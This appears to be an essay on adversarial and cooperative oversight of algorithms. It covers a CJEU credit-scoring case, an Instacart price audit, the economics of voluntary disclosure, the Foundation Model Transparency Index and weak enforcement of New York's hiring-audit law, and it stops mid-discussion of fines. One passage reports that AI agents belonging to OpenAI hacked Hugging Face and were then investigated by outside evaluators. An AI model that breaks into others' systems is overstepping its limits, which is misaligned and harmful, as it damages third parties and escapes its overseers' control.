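# Adversarial and cooperative oversight of algorithms when organisations will not disclose

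## What adversarial and cooperative oversight mean

Companies and public bodies use algorithms to decide who gets credit, who gets a job interview, what price a shopper sees and which posts people read. Oversight of an algorithm means finding out how it treats people, so that someone can be held responsible for the result. Oversight is cooperative when the organisation gives an examiner access, and adversarial when outsiders gather what evidence they can without its agreement. The choice between them matters most when the organisation does not want to explain what it does.

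In a small example from Austria, a mobile operator relied on an automated credit check by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria to refuse a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract that would have cost her €10 a month. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority because the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Passages of the later judgment on the legal site datenrecht.ch suggest that Dun & Bradstreet had given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data about her carried equal weight.

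On 23 October 2019 an Austrian court found that the company had broken the law. CK then had to go to another court, in Vienna, to enforce that ruling. According to cdbf.ch, the Vienna court thought she should receive at least the data, the formula behind the score and the concrete values. But it was unsure what the law required, so in February 2022 it asked the Court of Justice of the European Union, which answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. If the company claims trade secrets, it must show the material to an authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

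More than five years after CK won, judges were still working out what the win entitled her to. The right is also narrower than it sounds. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), grants it only where an automated decision has actually had a legal or similarly serious effect on the person. The possibility of such an effect is not enough.

### Audits and access

An audit is a structured check of an algorithmic system, or of the organisation running it, against a stated question or standard. The auditee is the company or public body whose system the auditor examines. Some definitions are narrower. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, count only assessments that aim at accountability and are independent of the team that built the system. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) reserves its proposed audits for examiners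 with formal access, and treats outside tests by journalists and campaigners as a useful but different activity. The wider definition suits a comparison better, because requiring access would rule out audits by outsiders by definition.

Black-box access is the ability only to send inputs to a system and see its outputs. Inside access covers what outsiders cannot see: code, model internals, training data, logs, documents or staff. Inside access can be partial. For example, an auditor may be able to adjust a model's parameters but know nothing of the meetings in which managers decided its purpose.

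CK had less than black-box access, because she saw one output, about herself, and could not submit a different age or address to see whether the answer changed. The Court suggested, among other things, that the company tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A tester with black-box access can find this out by changing the inputs.

### Consent and compulsion

Most examinations can be classified by whether they need the auditee's consent and whether a law compels the auditee. People often confuse the two, assuming that every audit under a legal duty is hostile or that every company that gives auditors access does so freely. Combining the two criteria gives four cases.

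| | No law compels the auditee | A law compels the auditee |
|---|---|---|
| **Consent needed** | Voluntary disclosure or cooperative audit | Legally required audit by a hired auditor |
| **Consent not needed** | Adversarial audit | Compelled access |

Voluntary disclosure is information that an organisation releases although no law requires it, such as Google's regular report on the content it removes. In a cooperative audit, the organisation goes further and gives an auditor access. The hiring-software company pymetrics, which scores job applicants on how they play online games, has done this more than once. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes one such audit, published in 2021 by Wilson and colleagues, who used the term "cooperative audit". Pymetrics employees briefed the auditors and helped them with the code, and the auditors concluded that the company had passed, with qualifications.

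For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) later obtained pymetrics's records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions, under an agreement that gave the company no power to edit or veto the research. US regulators look for statistically significant gaps where a group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the most-selected group's. No racial group fell below that line across all applications, but about 11% of positions showed such a gap for Black applicants. Outsiders could not have assembled these records themselves, and pymetrics did not have to share them.

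A legally required audit also depends partly on the company's consent. New York City's Local Law 144 requires companies that use AI in employment decisions to undergo an independent audit, but the auditor typically works under a contract with the company and with the access the company provides.

Compelled access does not require a contract with the company. On 17 January 2025, the European Commission used the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, to request internal documents on the social network X's recommender system, order X to preserve records of changes to its algorithms, and seek access to the interfaces that software uses to query the platform (Armangau, 2025, *European Commission seeks more information from X on algorithms*). Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission issued additional investigatory measures regarding X's recommender system* gives 15 February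 as the deadline for the documents. These measures were part of a formal investigation that did not require X's agreement. The Commission has since widened the inquiry to cover X's switch to a recommender based on the AI model Grok, according to the Law Society Gazette's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU*.

In an adversarial audit, the auditor has neither the auditee's consent nor a legal power to rely on. In September 2025 the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, with Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union, had volunteers fill identical baskets on the grocery platform Instacart, from the same stores at the same time. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) found that 74% of the items appeared at more than one price. A dozen eggs at one Safeway in Washington cost from $3.99 to $4.79. Of the 437 participants, 193 supplied usable records, and they were not a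 representative sample of Americans. This hardly affects the finding that prices differed, but it would matter for estimating what the average household pays.

The testers also looked for a link between the prices and shoppers' age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart, and found no statistically significant one. Instacart said it assigned the prices at random. Fortune reported in *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) that the company stopped supporting such tests on 22 December.

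### Cases that strain the definitions

A company that publishes part of its code is making a voluntary disclosure. If an outsider then studies that code without being asked, the study is an adversarial audit, even though the company chose to publish the code. The *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* (2023) by Eticas, a group that carries out such audits, lists examining open-source code as one method. The Court's remark about bare algorithms is a reason not to expect too much from partial code.

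An auditor whom the law requires but the auditee pays is harder to place. Birhane and colleagues call such auditors "internal" because they have a contract with their target, and include the DSA's "independent auditors" in that group. In the table, they belong with the hired auditors, on the consent side. If a government chose and paid the auditor, and the company had no say in the access, the same examination would count as compelled access. Payment affects auditor independence, meaning the auditor's freedom from the auditee in money, choice of questions and right to publish, and an audit required by law can still be weak on all three.

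A company may also invite investigators in after something has gone wrong. In 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research then worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) opens with a statement about what OpenAI had redacted. This was a cooperative audit because OpenAI agreed to it, though it may have had strong reasons to do so after the incident. Even when a company consents under pressure, it keeps some control over what the investigators see and publish.

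### Where the contrast comes from

The adversarial approach to algorithms owes much to *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting* (2013), a report for journalists by Nicholas Diakopoulos that came out in 2014. Diakopoulos first asked when transparency works. Organisations sometimes disclose by choice, because publicity or competition rewards it. Where nothing rewards disclosure, governments can require it, but the results had been mixed. Public restaurant inspection scores had worked well, while nutrition labels had done little about obesity. Disclosure rules that governments impose on themselves could fail outright. A US law of 2007 requires federal agencies to report on their data mining, and in 2012 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that it had done none. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked about the National Security Agency contradicted this.

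Diakopoulos proposed "a different, more adversarial approach" for cases where neither law nor self-interest prompts disclosure. He meant reverse engineering, which involves varying a system's inputs, recording its outputs and developing a theory of how it works. He called this complementary to transparency and urged reporters to interview designers as well. One of his own cases shows why. The news organisation ProPublica collected thousands of emails from Barack Obama's 2012 campaign and inferred in one instance that the campaign was targeting people by age. It later learned that the campaign had actually used donation history, which correlated with age.

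By 2023 the distinction was standard in the auditing literature. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) describes adversarial audits as the work of independent actors without privileged access, who mainly want to expose harms. In collaborative audits, the provider and the auditor work together to provide assurance. Consent is a cleaner test than access or purpose, which usually go along with it but need not. A leaked document gives an outsider inside access that the organisation never agreed to, and Bommasani and colleagues exposed a racial disparity using data that the company had supplied.

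Publications on auditing define some of the same terms differently, which can confuse readers. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) summarises a 2014 taxonomy by Sandvig and colleagues in which a "collaborative" audit is one where researchers recruit a crowd of testers, without any help from the company. The Instacart study would nearly fit this definition. Mökander and colleagues use "internal" to mean a company's own audit staff, while Eticas applies it to independent auditors who work with the developers.

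### The argument and its rival

The case for adversarial scrutiny has five premises.

1. People affected by an algorithm need information that the organisation holds.
2. The organisation will not give it willingly.
3. A legal duty alone does not reliably produce it.
4. Outsiders can establish enough without the organisation's consent.
5. Doing so is worth its costs.

If the first three hold, people have a need that neither goodwill nor law is meeting. If the last two also hold, adversarial audits can meet that need with acceptable downsides. It follows that oversight should not have to wait for permission, but not that other forms of oversight should stop.

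CK's case supports the third premise, as far as one case can, since she had a legal right and a court ruling but still had no explanation. It is harder to reconcile with the fourth, because volunteers with phones could show that Instacart's prices differed but could not have told CK why her credit check failed. What counts as "enough" therefore depends on whether people need to know that a pattern exists, what causes it, or why one decision went against them. Adversarial audits find instances of bias and help regulators and the public ask better questions, but Eticas concedes that they do not aim to assess a whole system conclusively.

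The second premise also has exceptions, such as pymetrics. But companies that agree to an audit probably differ from those that refuse, so their openness is weak evidence about the others.

Supporters of cooperative oversight argue instead that it yields deeper knowledge and faster repair. Mökander and colleagues hold that audits of large language models need providers' active collaboration to be feasible and effective, because providers have the resources and expertise to evaluate the models and can use the findings in the next design. *P2NIA* (2025) adds a statistical reason. An auditor who does not know the make-up of a platform's real users has to guess it when choosing test inputs, and a wrong guess skews the estimate of how the system treats people. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns the developers of the most advanced AI models, includes "deep, secure access to non-public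 information" in its definition of an audit.

These objections count against the fourth premise, and partly against the fifth, since a shallow or mistaken audit achieves little for the effort it takes. They don't address the second premise, where the rival view is itself weak, because everything it promises depends on the organisation agreeing to cooperate. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use their non-public information. *Access Denied* (2025), which also supports better access for auditors, notes that corporate pressure ended an investigation of Instagram's algorithms by the research group AlgorithmWatch. On speed, Instacart dropped its price tests in the same month that the audit appeared, although the auditors had no inside access to the company.

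## Why organisations stay silent about their algorithms

The case for adversarial scrutiny assumes that organisations will not willingly give people the information they need, but a well-known result in economics suggests that many would. If disclosure costs nothing and people can check it, a company with a good algorithm gains by showing how good it is. People then think less of the companies that say nothing, which gives the better ones among them a reason to disclose too. In theory this process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst companies are silent.

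*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrated the idea with a seller of apples in closed boxes, who may be vague but may not lie. If he says that a box holds at least six apples, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If he says nothing, they should assume that the box is empty. He therefore does best to state the exact number. The seller has no competitors, so only buyers' inferences press him to disclose.

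In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a similar result for a salesman who can hide any of his data about a product but cannot falsify it. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", treating whatever is missing as bad news, so the salesman does best to reveal everything relevant to the purchase.

### Unravelling in numbers

Suppose that companies' algorithms come in five equally common quality levels, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and each company knows its own level. People value a disclosing company at its true level and a silent one at the average level of all silent companies. The table covers two cases, one where disclosure is free and one where it costs 1.2. In both, all companies start out silent and disclose whenever they would gain by it.

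| Cost | Round | Silent levels | Value of silence | Who discloses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | Levels 4 and 5 |
| 0 | 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | Level 3 |
| 0 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1.5 | Level 2 |
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | Nobody |
| 1.2 | 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | Level 5, which keeps 3.8 |
| 1.2 | 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Level 4, which keeps 2.8 |
| 1.2 | 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | Nobody, as level 3 would keep only 1.8 |

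If disclosure has no cost, only companies at level 1 stay silent, but the cost keeps companies at levels 2 and 3 silent too. Boyan Jovanovic in 1982 and Robert Verrecchia in 1983 analysed this kind of case, in which a silent company may be mediocre rather than terrible.

How many companies stay silent depends on the size of the cost and on what people expect. In this example, any cost below 0.5 would still leave only level 1 silent, so a little paperwork should not stop companies from disclosing. If people already expected level 3 to disclose, they would value silence at only 1.5, and level 3 would prefer to disclose and keep 1.8. The same cost can therefore keep more companies silent where silence is already normal.

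### Why the result often fails for algorithms

A company that already has test results can publish them at almost no direct cost. The larger costs are indirect, such as helping a competitor or inviting a lawsuit. Making the information understandable can also be expensive. Grossman excluded such cases from his main result, and gave the example of a doctor who would need to teach a patient years of medicine to explain his research on ulcers. Most of a company's customers would likewise need a lot of teaching to understand its published code.

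The result also requires people to be sure that the company has something to disclose. If they are not sure, sellers with sufficiently bad news can hide among sellers who have no news, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985 and *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains.

Suppose five of ten companies have never tested their algorithms, and the average quality of those algorithms is 3. The other five have tested theirs and found levels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The companies at levels 3, 4 and 5 disclose their results. Those at levels 1 and 2 stay silent alongside the five untested companies, and the average for all seven is about 2.6. Outsiders who can't tell the seven apart judge each by that average, so the companies at levels 1 and 2 do better than they would by telling the truth, even though nobody is naive and disclosure is free. The example fits algorithms well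 because an outsider usually can't tell whether a company has compared its error rates for men and women.

Milgrom assumes the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something. That is a demanding assumption for algorithms, because a company might run twenty tests and publish only its three best results, without disclosing that it ran the others. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer's scepticism doesn't make him disclose the rest.

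Real people are less sceptical than the buyers in these models. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a laboratory game in which one player held private information and chose whether to reveal it to another. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected the other player to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Someone refused credit by a bank gets little such feedback, because she seldom finds out what the bank withheld. According to a VoxEU column, policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence".

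Some people do not know there is anything to ask about. In *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014) modelled a monopolist whose product may have a harmful side effect that only some consumers have thought of. The company is less likely to disclose when a larger share of consumers is unaware. It discloses more if it can inform the aware consumers without alerting the others. A software supplier could do something similar by answering corporate clients' detailed questions under contract while telling the public nothing.

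Even a perfectly sceptical person may have no way to make a company pay for its silence. In Grossman's model buyers offer less money. But CK, the Austrian woman who failed a credit check, was not Dun & Bradstreet's customer. The mobile operator was, and it could be satisfied with a score that predicted unpaid bills whether or not CK understood it. Job applicants are in the same position towards the companies that sell hiring software, and people who depend on a public body usually cannot take their business elsewhere. This seems to me*—*

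though the models leave it out*—*the biggest gap between the theory and algorithms that judge people.

### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

Requiring companies to publish their test results can lead them to stop testing. Suppose a company does not know its level, a test costs 0.2, and the law obliges it to publish any result. If it doesn't test, it can truthfully say that it has no results, and people value it at the overall average of 3. If it does test, it can expect an average valuation of 3, which leaves 2.8 after the cost of the test. It is therefore better off not testing, especially if it suspects that the result would be bad.

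Now suppose the company may hide its results. If people still value silence at 3, the company can publish a 4 or a 5 and withhold anything lower. Its average outcome rises to 3.6, or 3.4 after paying for the test, so it tests. As people realise that silent companies have probably tested and disliked the result, silence loses value and unravelling begins. When the public is sceptical, people may learn more if disclosure is voluntary than if it is compulsory, a paradox that Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite described in 1985.

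Polinsky and Shavell (2012) discuss the same problem for dangerous products, where making companies liable for not disclosing known risks can also discourage them from looking for risks.

Less testing isn't always a loss, because some information only lets a seller learn in advance what a thing is worth, and paying to discover it adds nothing for society. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that requiring sellers to disclose is socially desirable. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* qualifies this conclusion for cases where owners already know more than buyers before they investigate. Mandatory disclosure then no longer gives the best outcome, and voluntary disclosure can sometimes do better.

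Both analyses concern sales between a buyer and a seller. A test for bias can also benefit people outside the sale, because a company that finds a fault can fix it before rejecting more applicants. Since those applicants don't pay for the test, the company has too little reason to run it, and a rule that gives it even less reason does harm.

A duty to test removes the problem, because the company can no longer choose ignorance. New York City's hiring law, for example, requires an audit and a published summary. A duty to test would help somewhat even without a duty to publish, since everyone would know that a silent company has results. But someone other than the company has to decide what the test covers and check that it took place. Otherwise the company can choose an easy test or decide that the law doesn't apply to its system. Testing by an outsider also removes the benefit of not knowing.

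### What AI developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about their foundation models, the large AI models on which many other products run. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators for the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Of these indicators, 34 concern the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its risks, and 36 concern its use and effects.

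The researchers asked 23 companies to report on their flagship models as of May 2025. Seven did, and the researchers compiled reports on another six from public sources. Two researchers scored each answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then correct or add to their answers, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
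| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | not scored | 32 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | not scored | 26 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | not scored | 14 |
| xAI | not scored | 14 |

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. The fall in 2025 overstates the change in companies' behaviour. The researchers made the questions stricter, and only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, while 55 were new. They also scored a somewhat different set of companies. Anthropic and Mistral had written their own reports in 2024, which could include information that no outsider could find, but in 2025 the researchers relied on public documents for both.

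But other evidence also points to a decline. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from the university centre behind the project, 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports, compared with 30% in 2025. Some companies also stopped answering particular questions. AI21 Labs, for example, gave the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

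Companies' disclosures follow the pattern of Milgrom's salesman. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only two supplied the code and prompts needed to repeat them. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. An outsider cannot tell whether the other nine had bad results, incomplete results or none. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, even though a model can score misleadingly well on questions it has already seen.

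Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46, although IBM's openness would have put pressure on the companies below it if unravelling worked fully. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the differences mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, rather than to industry-wide incentives.

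However, incentives can differ between companies. The three top-ranked companies all sell mainly to businesses, which take on some of the risk when they build on a model and so have reason to ask about it. Their ranking suggests that this kind of transparency can be appropriate for companies that serve other businesses, although one such company declined to take part because it thought otherwise.

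The second premise is therefore too strong if it means that organisations disclose nothing. They voluntarily disclose a good deal, especially when it helps them sell, but much less evidence of possible harm. The index covers only prominent AI developers, and a credit agency or a supplier of hiring software may face less public pressure than those developers do.

### The reasons organisations give

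Companies can have legitimate reasons for secrecy. Anthropic described the information as proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google gave more specific reasons, including trade secrets, the risk of reverse engineering and the lack of standard methods for measuring environmental effects. Such reasons usually justify withholding only some facts, and many justify withholding them from the public but not from a regulator or a vetted auditor.

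Trade secrecy is a sound reason to withhold whatever would help a competitor copy a system, such as its source code. Google did not publish how much computing power it used, arguing that competitors could draw inferences by combining the figure with details of the model's size, design and data. This is plausible, but it justifies withholding only as many of those details as necessary to prevent such inferences. Trade secrecy does not justify withholding test results, because a competitor cannot rebuild a hiring model just from knowing that it rejects more women than men.

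IBM earned every point for data and computing power, which shows that a company can disclose this information and stay in business. But IBM said its model cost about $10 million, and a company that has spent far more may have more to lose. Confidential access addresses most of the concern in either case, as long as the examiner does not also work for competitors. The EU court took this approach in CK's case.

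Gaming is a problem when people can change what an algorithm measures without changing what it is supposed to detect. Job applicants can add keywords to a CV and spammers can reword a message, so publishing the exact rules would make CV screening and spam filtering less accurate. Gaming is a much weaker reason for secrecy when the inputs are hard to change, such as a person's age, and it is no reason at all when the change is desirable, such as a borrower starting to pay bills on time. Publishing overall error rates gives applicants almost nothing to exploit. A regulator can examine the exact rules without publishing them, but this still leaves a rejected applicant without an explanation.

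Privacy is a good reason to withhold individual records, and sometimes figures about very small groups, but a poor reason to withhold broad statistics. Anthropic, for example, has published findings drawn from a million consumer conversations with its models. Privacy is also a weak reason to refuse someone like CK, who asked about her own data. Auditors may still need individual records to find out how an algorithm treats different groups. Letting them work on a secure system with names removed reduces the privacy risk but does not eliminate it, because a detailed record can identify a person even without a name.

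Security can justify withholding details of an unrepaired weakness or the precise signals that a fraud detector uses. Google also cited data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the sources from which a model learns. This risk is a reason to withhold a list of vulnerable websites, but hardly to withhold the broad types of data. Eight of the 13 companies in the index described how they protect their models from theft, including Google and Anthropic, which had cited security as a reason for silence on other questions. A vetted examiner can usually see sensitive material safely, especially on the company's own premises, where METR's staff worked during their investigation at OpenAI.

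Legal liability is different because confidential access may make the company's position worse. Wan and colleagues point out that reporting risks could lead to lawsuits from harmed people and businesses, and that copyright cases discourage companies from describing their training data. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Fear of liability can therefore be rational, but it is a weak justification for secrecy when the information would show that the company had wronged someone. It is a better justification for withholding preliminary results, because a court or newspaper might misread them and engineers might stop recording them if every note could become evidence.

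A regulator can't easily meet this concern, since it may be the body that imposes the fine. A private auditor can promise confidentiality, but a court may still be able to order it to hand over the findings. So if a company refuses even a confidential examination, the cost of the work or fear of what the examiner would find is a more convincing explanation than trade secrets or gaming. Lawmakers could encourage openness by barring the use of voluntarily reported findings against the company that reported them, but people the algorithm had harmed might then lose the evidence they needed to claim compensation.

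## Laws that require disclosure, and what they have produced

The third premise is that a law requiring companies to publish evidence of harm does not, by itself, reliably give people the information they need. Such a law is an obvious remedy if companies publish what helps them and withhold that evidence.

Each form of mandated transparency depends on somebody acting on it. A duty to publish works only if people find the information, understand it and can use it, for example by applying for a different job. A duty to commission an audit requires an auditor who gets the relevant data and asks useful questions, and someone to check the audit afterwards. A duty to report incidents depends on the company recognising an event as reportable and the regulator responding. In each case, the company usually decides first whether the law applies to it.

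### What Local Law 144 requires

On 5 July 2023, New York City began enforcing its *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which covers software used to screen people for a job or promotion. An employer may not use such an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has carried out a bias audit, which compares the tool's results across groups, within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also notify candidates who live in the city and tell them which characteristics the tool assesses.

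The law covers software that uses statistics or machine learning to produce a score, ranking, classification or recommendation, but only if the output "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this happens only when the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other sources, including people.

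An employer might combine a software score with an interview and a work sample. If the weights are 40%, 30% and 30%, the law covers the software. If each counts for a third, the software does not outweigh the others and the employer needs no audit, although the score may still determine who gets the job. Two employers can therefore use the same product and have different duties. The law also does not cover software that searches a CV database for people to invite, because those people have not applied yet.

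The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. In the city's example, 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%) move forward. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 divided by 51.7, or 0.84, just above the four-fifths (0.8) level that US regulators use as a warning sign.

The auditor must also calculate the ratio for combinations of sex and race, which can reveal gaps that don't appear in the separate figures. In the same example, the ratio is 0.98 for women as a whole and 0.85 for Native American applicants, but 0.79 for Native American women. However, the example includes only 17 Native American women, and the auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary gives the group's size and selection rate.

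For software that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a large disparity. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00, meaning no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, women are selected at a quarter of the men's rate.

Local Law 144 does not define a failing result. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and the law would still allow it to use the tool, though doing so might break laws against discrimination. Illinois has gone further. According to Cunningham and Witt (2026), amendments to its employment law in force since 1 January 2026 require notice of AI use in employment and also prohibit discriminatory use.

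A New York employer that breaks the law faces a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Every day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation, and failures to notify candidates count separately.

### What employers published

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues asked 155 students to look for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, as a job seeker might. The students worked in October and November 2023 and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The team checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask what the students had missed. This turned up two more reports, bringing the totals to 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York City at the time, 14 had posted a report.

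The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer without a report might not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have commissioned an audit and withheld the results, or posted them somewhere hard to find. Missing notices may also have an innocent explanation, because employers can send them by post or email, and the students would not have received these without applying.

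Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many do not. Of the 26 employers that answered their letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. The Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* also reported that some employers had given up the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. Giving up a tool may protect applicants from bias, but they do not learn whether the tool was biased.

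The published reports looked reassuring, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues for a companion study in 2024 said that, in their experience, many of the tools on the market, if not most, fall below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit. Wright and colleagues know of an employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

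The auditors' interviews are second-hand evidence about unnamed clients, who may not be typical companies. But the employers had a motive not to publish, because a ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant or a federal regulator bring a discrimination case. A lawyer might reasonably advise that breaking Local Law 144 is the smaller risk.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a later and larger study, found less favourable results. It covers every report the researchers could find up to early November 2024, which came to 44 reports on 116 audits, and 53% of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This conflicts less with the earlier study than it seems, because an audit can contain more than 20 ratios and a single low one is enough to put it in the 53%. The results also show that the law has had some success, since some employers published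 unflattering figures that outsiders would probably never have seen otherwise.

The figures are often unreliable. In 83% of the audits, the employer did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and the auditor left those people out of the figures. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the highest and lowest ratio each group could have. If a group has *a* known applicants, *s* of them selected, and *x* applicants are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*).

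The city's example includes 250 people whose race or sex is unknown. If all of them were Black and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 170 out of 640, or 26.6%, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.84 to 0.51. If the tool selected all of them, the ratio would rise to 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group, however. When the researchers assumed instead that they had the same mix of backgrounds as the known applicants, the share fell to 28%, which is still high for a test meant to settle whether a tool treats groups alike.

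Other faults came from how the auditors chose their data. The rules let an auditor use invented "test data" when there are too few real records, and 16% of the reports used it. One auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, which can't show how the real tool treats people. The rules also let employers that use the same tool pool their records. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on the vendor HireVue's tools probably included results from the same analyses, and readers could not tell how much of the data came from any one employer.

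Finding the reports took six researchers hundreds of hours, because the city keeps no central collection and some employers replaced last year's report with a new one at the same web address. Of 25 reports from 2023, only 13 were followed by a 2024 report. Job seekers are unlikely to do this work, and the students in the earlier study judged that the reports they found explained too little to help anyone decide whether to apply.

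### How the city enforced it

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144 and until recently relied mostly on complaints to do so. In June 2025 its commissioner told the city council that the department had not received many complaints. Mayuga (2025) said in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the department lacked expertise in AI and discrimination, had received no new resources for the law when it passed, and took an "education-first approach".

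The small number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because people may not know how to complain. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 report. The Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Their summary appears on the website of DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits.

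The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, concerning the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way employers had posted the results. None of these had yet been proved, but a few borderline judgements cannot explain such a large difference.

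All 32 companies the department reviewed had already published audits. The department took their names from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, who had worked without anyone's permission. The review therefore covered only employers that had at least tried to comply, and an employer that published nothing had little reason to fear it.

The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff and use the city's technology office to check audits. But it declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about, to study why complaints were so rare, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the Comptroller had found. It said that it lacked the resources and that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It was unlikely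 to find such evidence without looking at employers that publish nothing.

Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research division and an early focus that includes algorithmic decision-making. It advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that the city's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools and hiring software affect employees. These developments make enforcement more likely, but none is a penalty under Local Law 144.

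### What breaking the law costs

An employer that cares only about money will compare the price of an audit with the expected penalty for skipping it, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. The highest fine for using one unaudited tool every day for a year would be $546,500, based on $500 for the first day and $1,500 for each of the other 364. (*Null Compliance* gives $547,500, which is $1,500 for all 365 days.) Fines for missing notices could raise the total.

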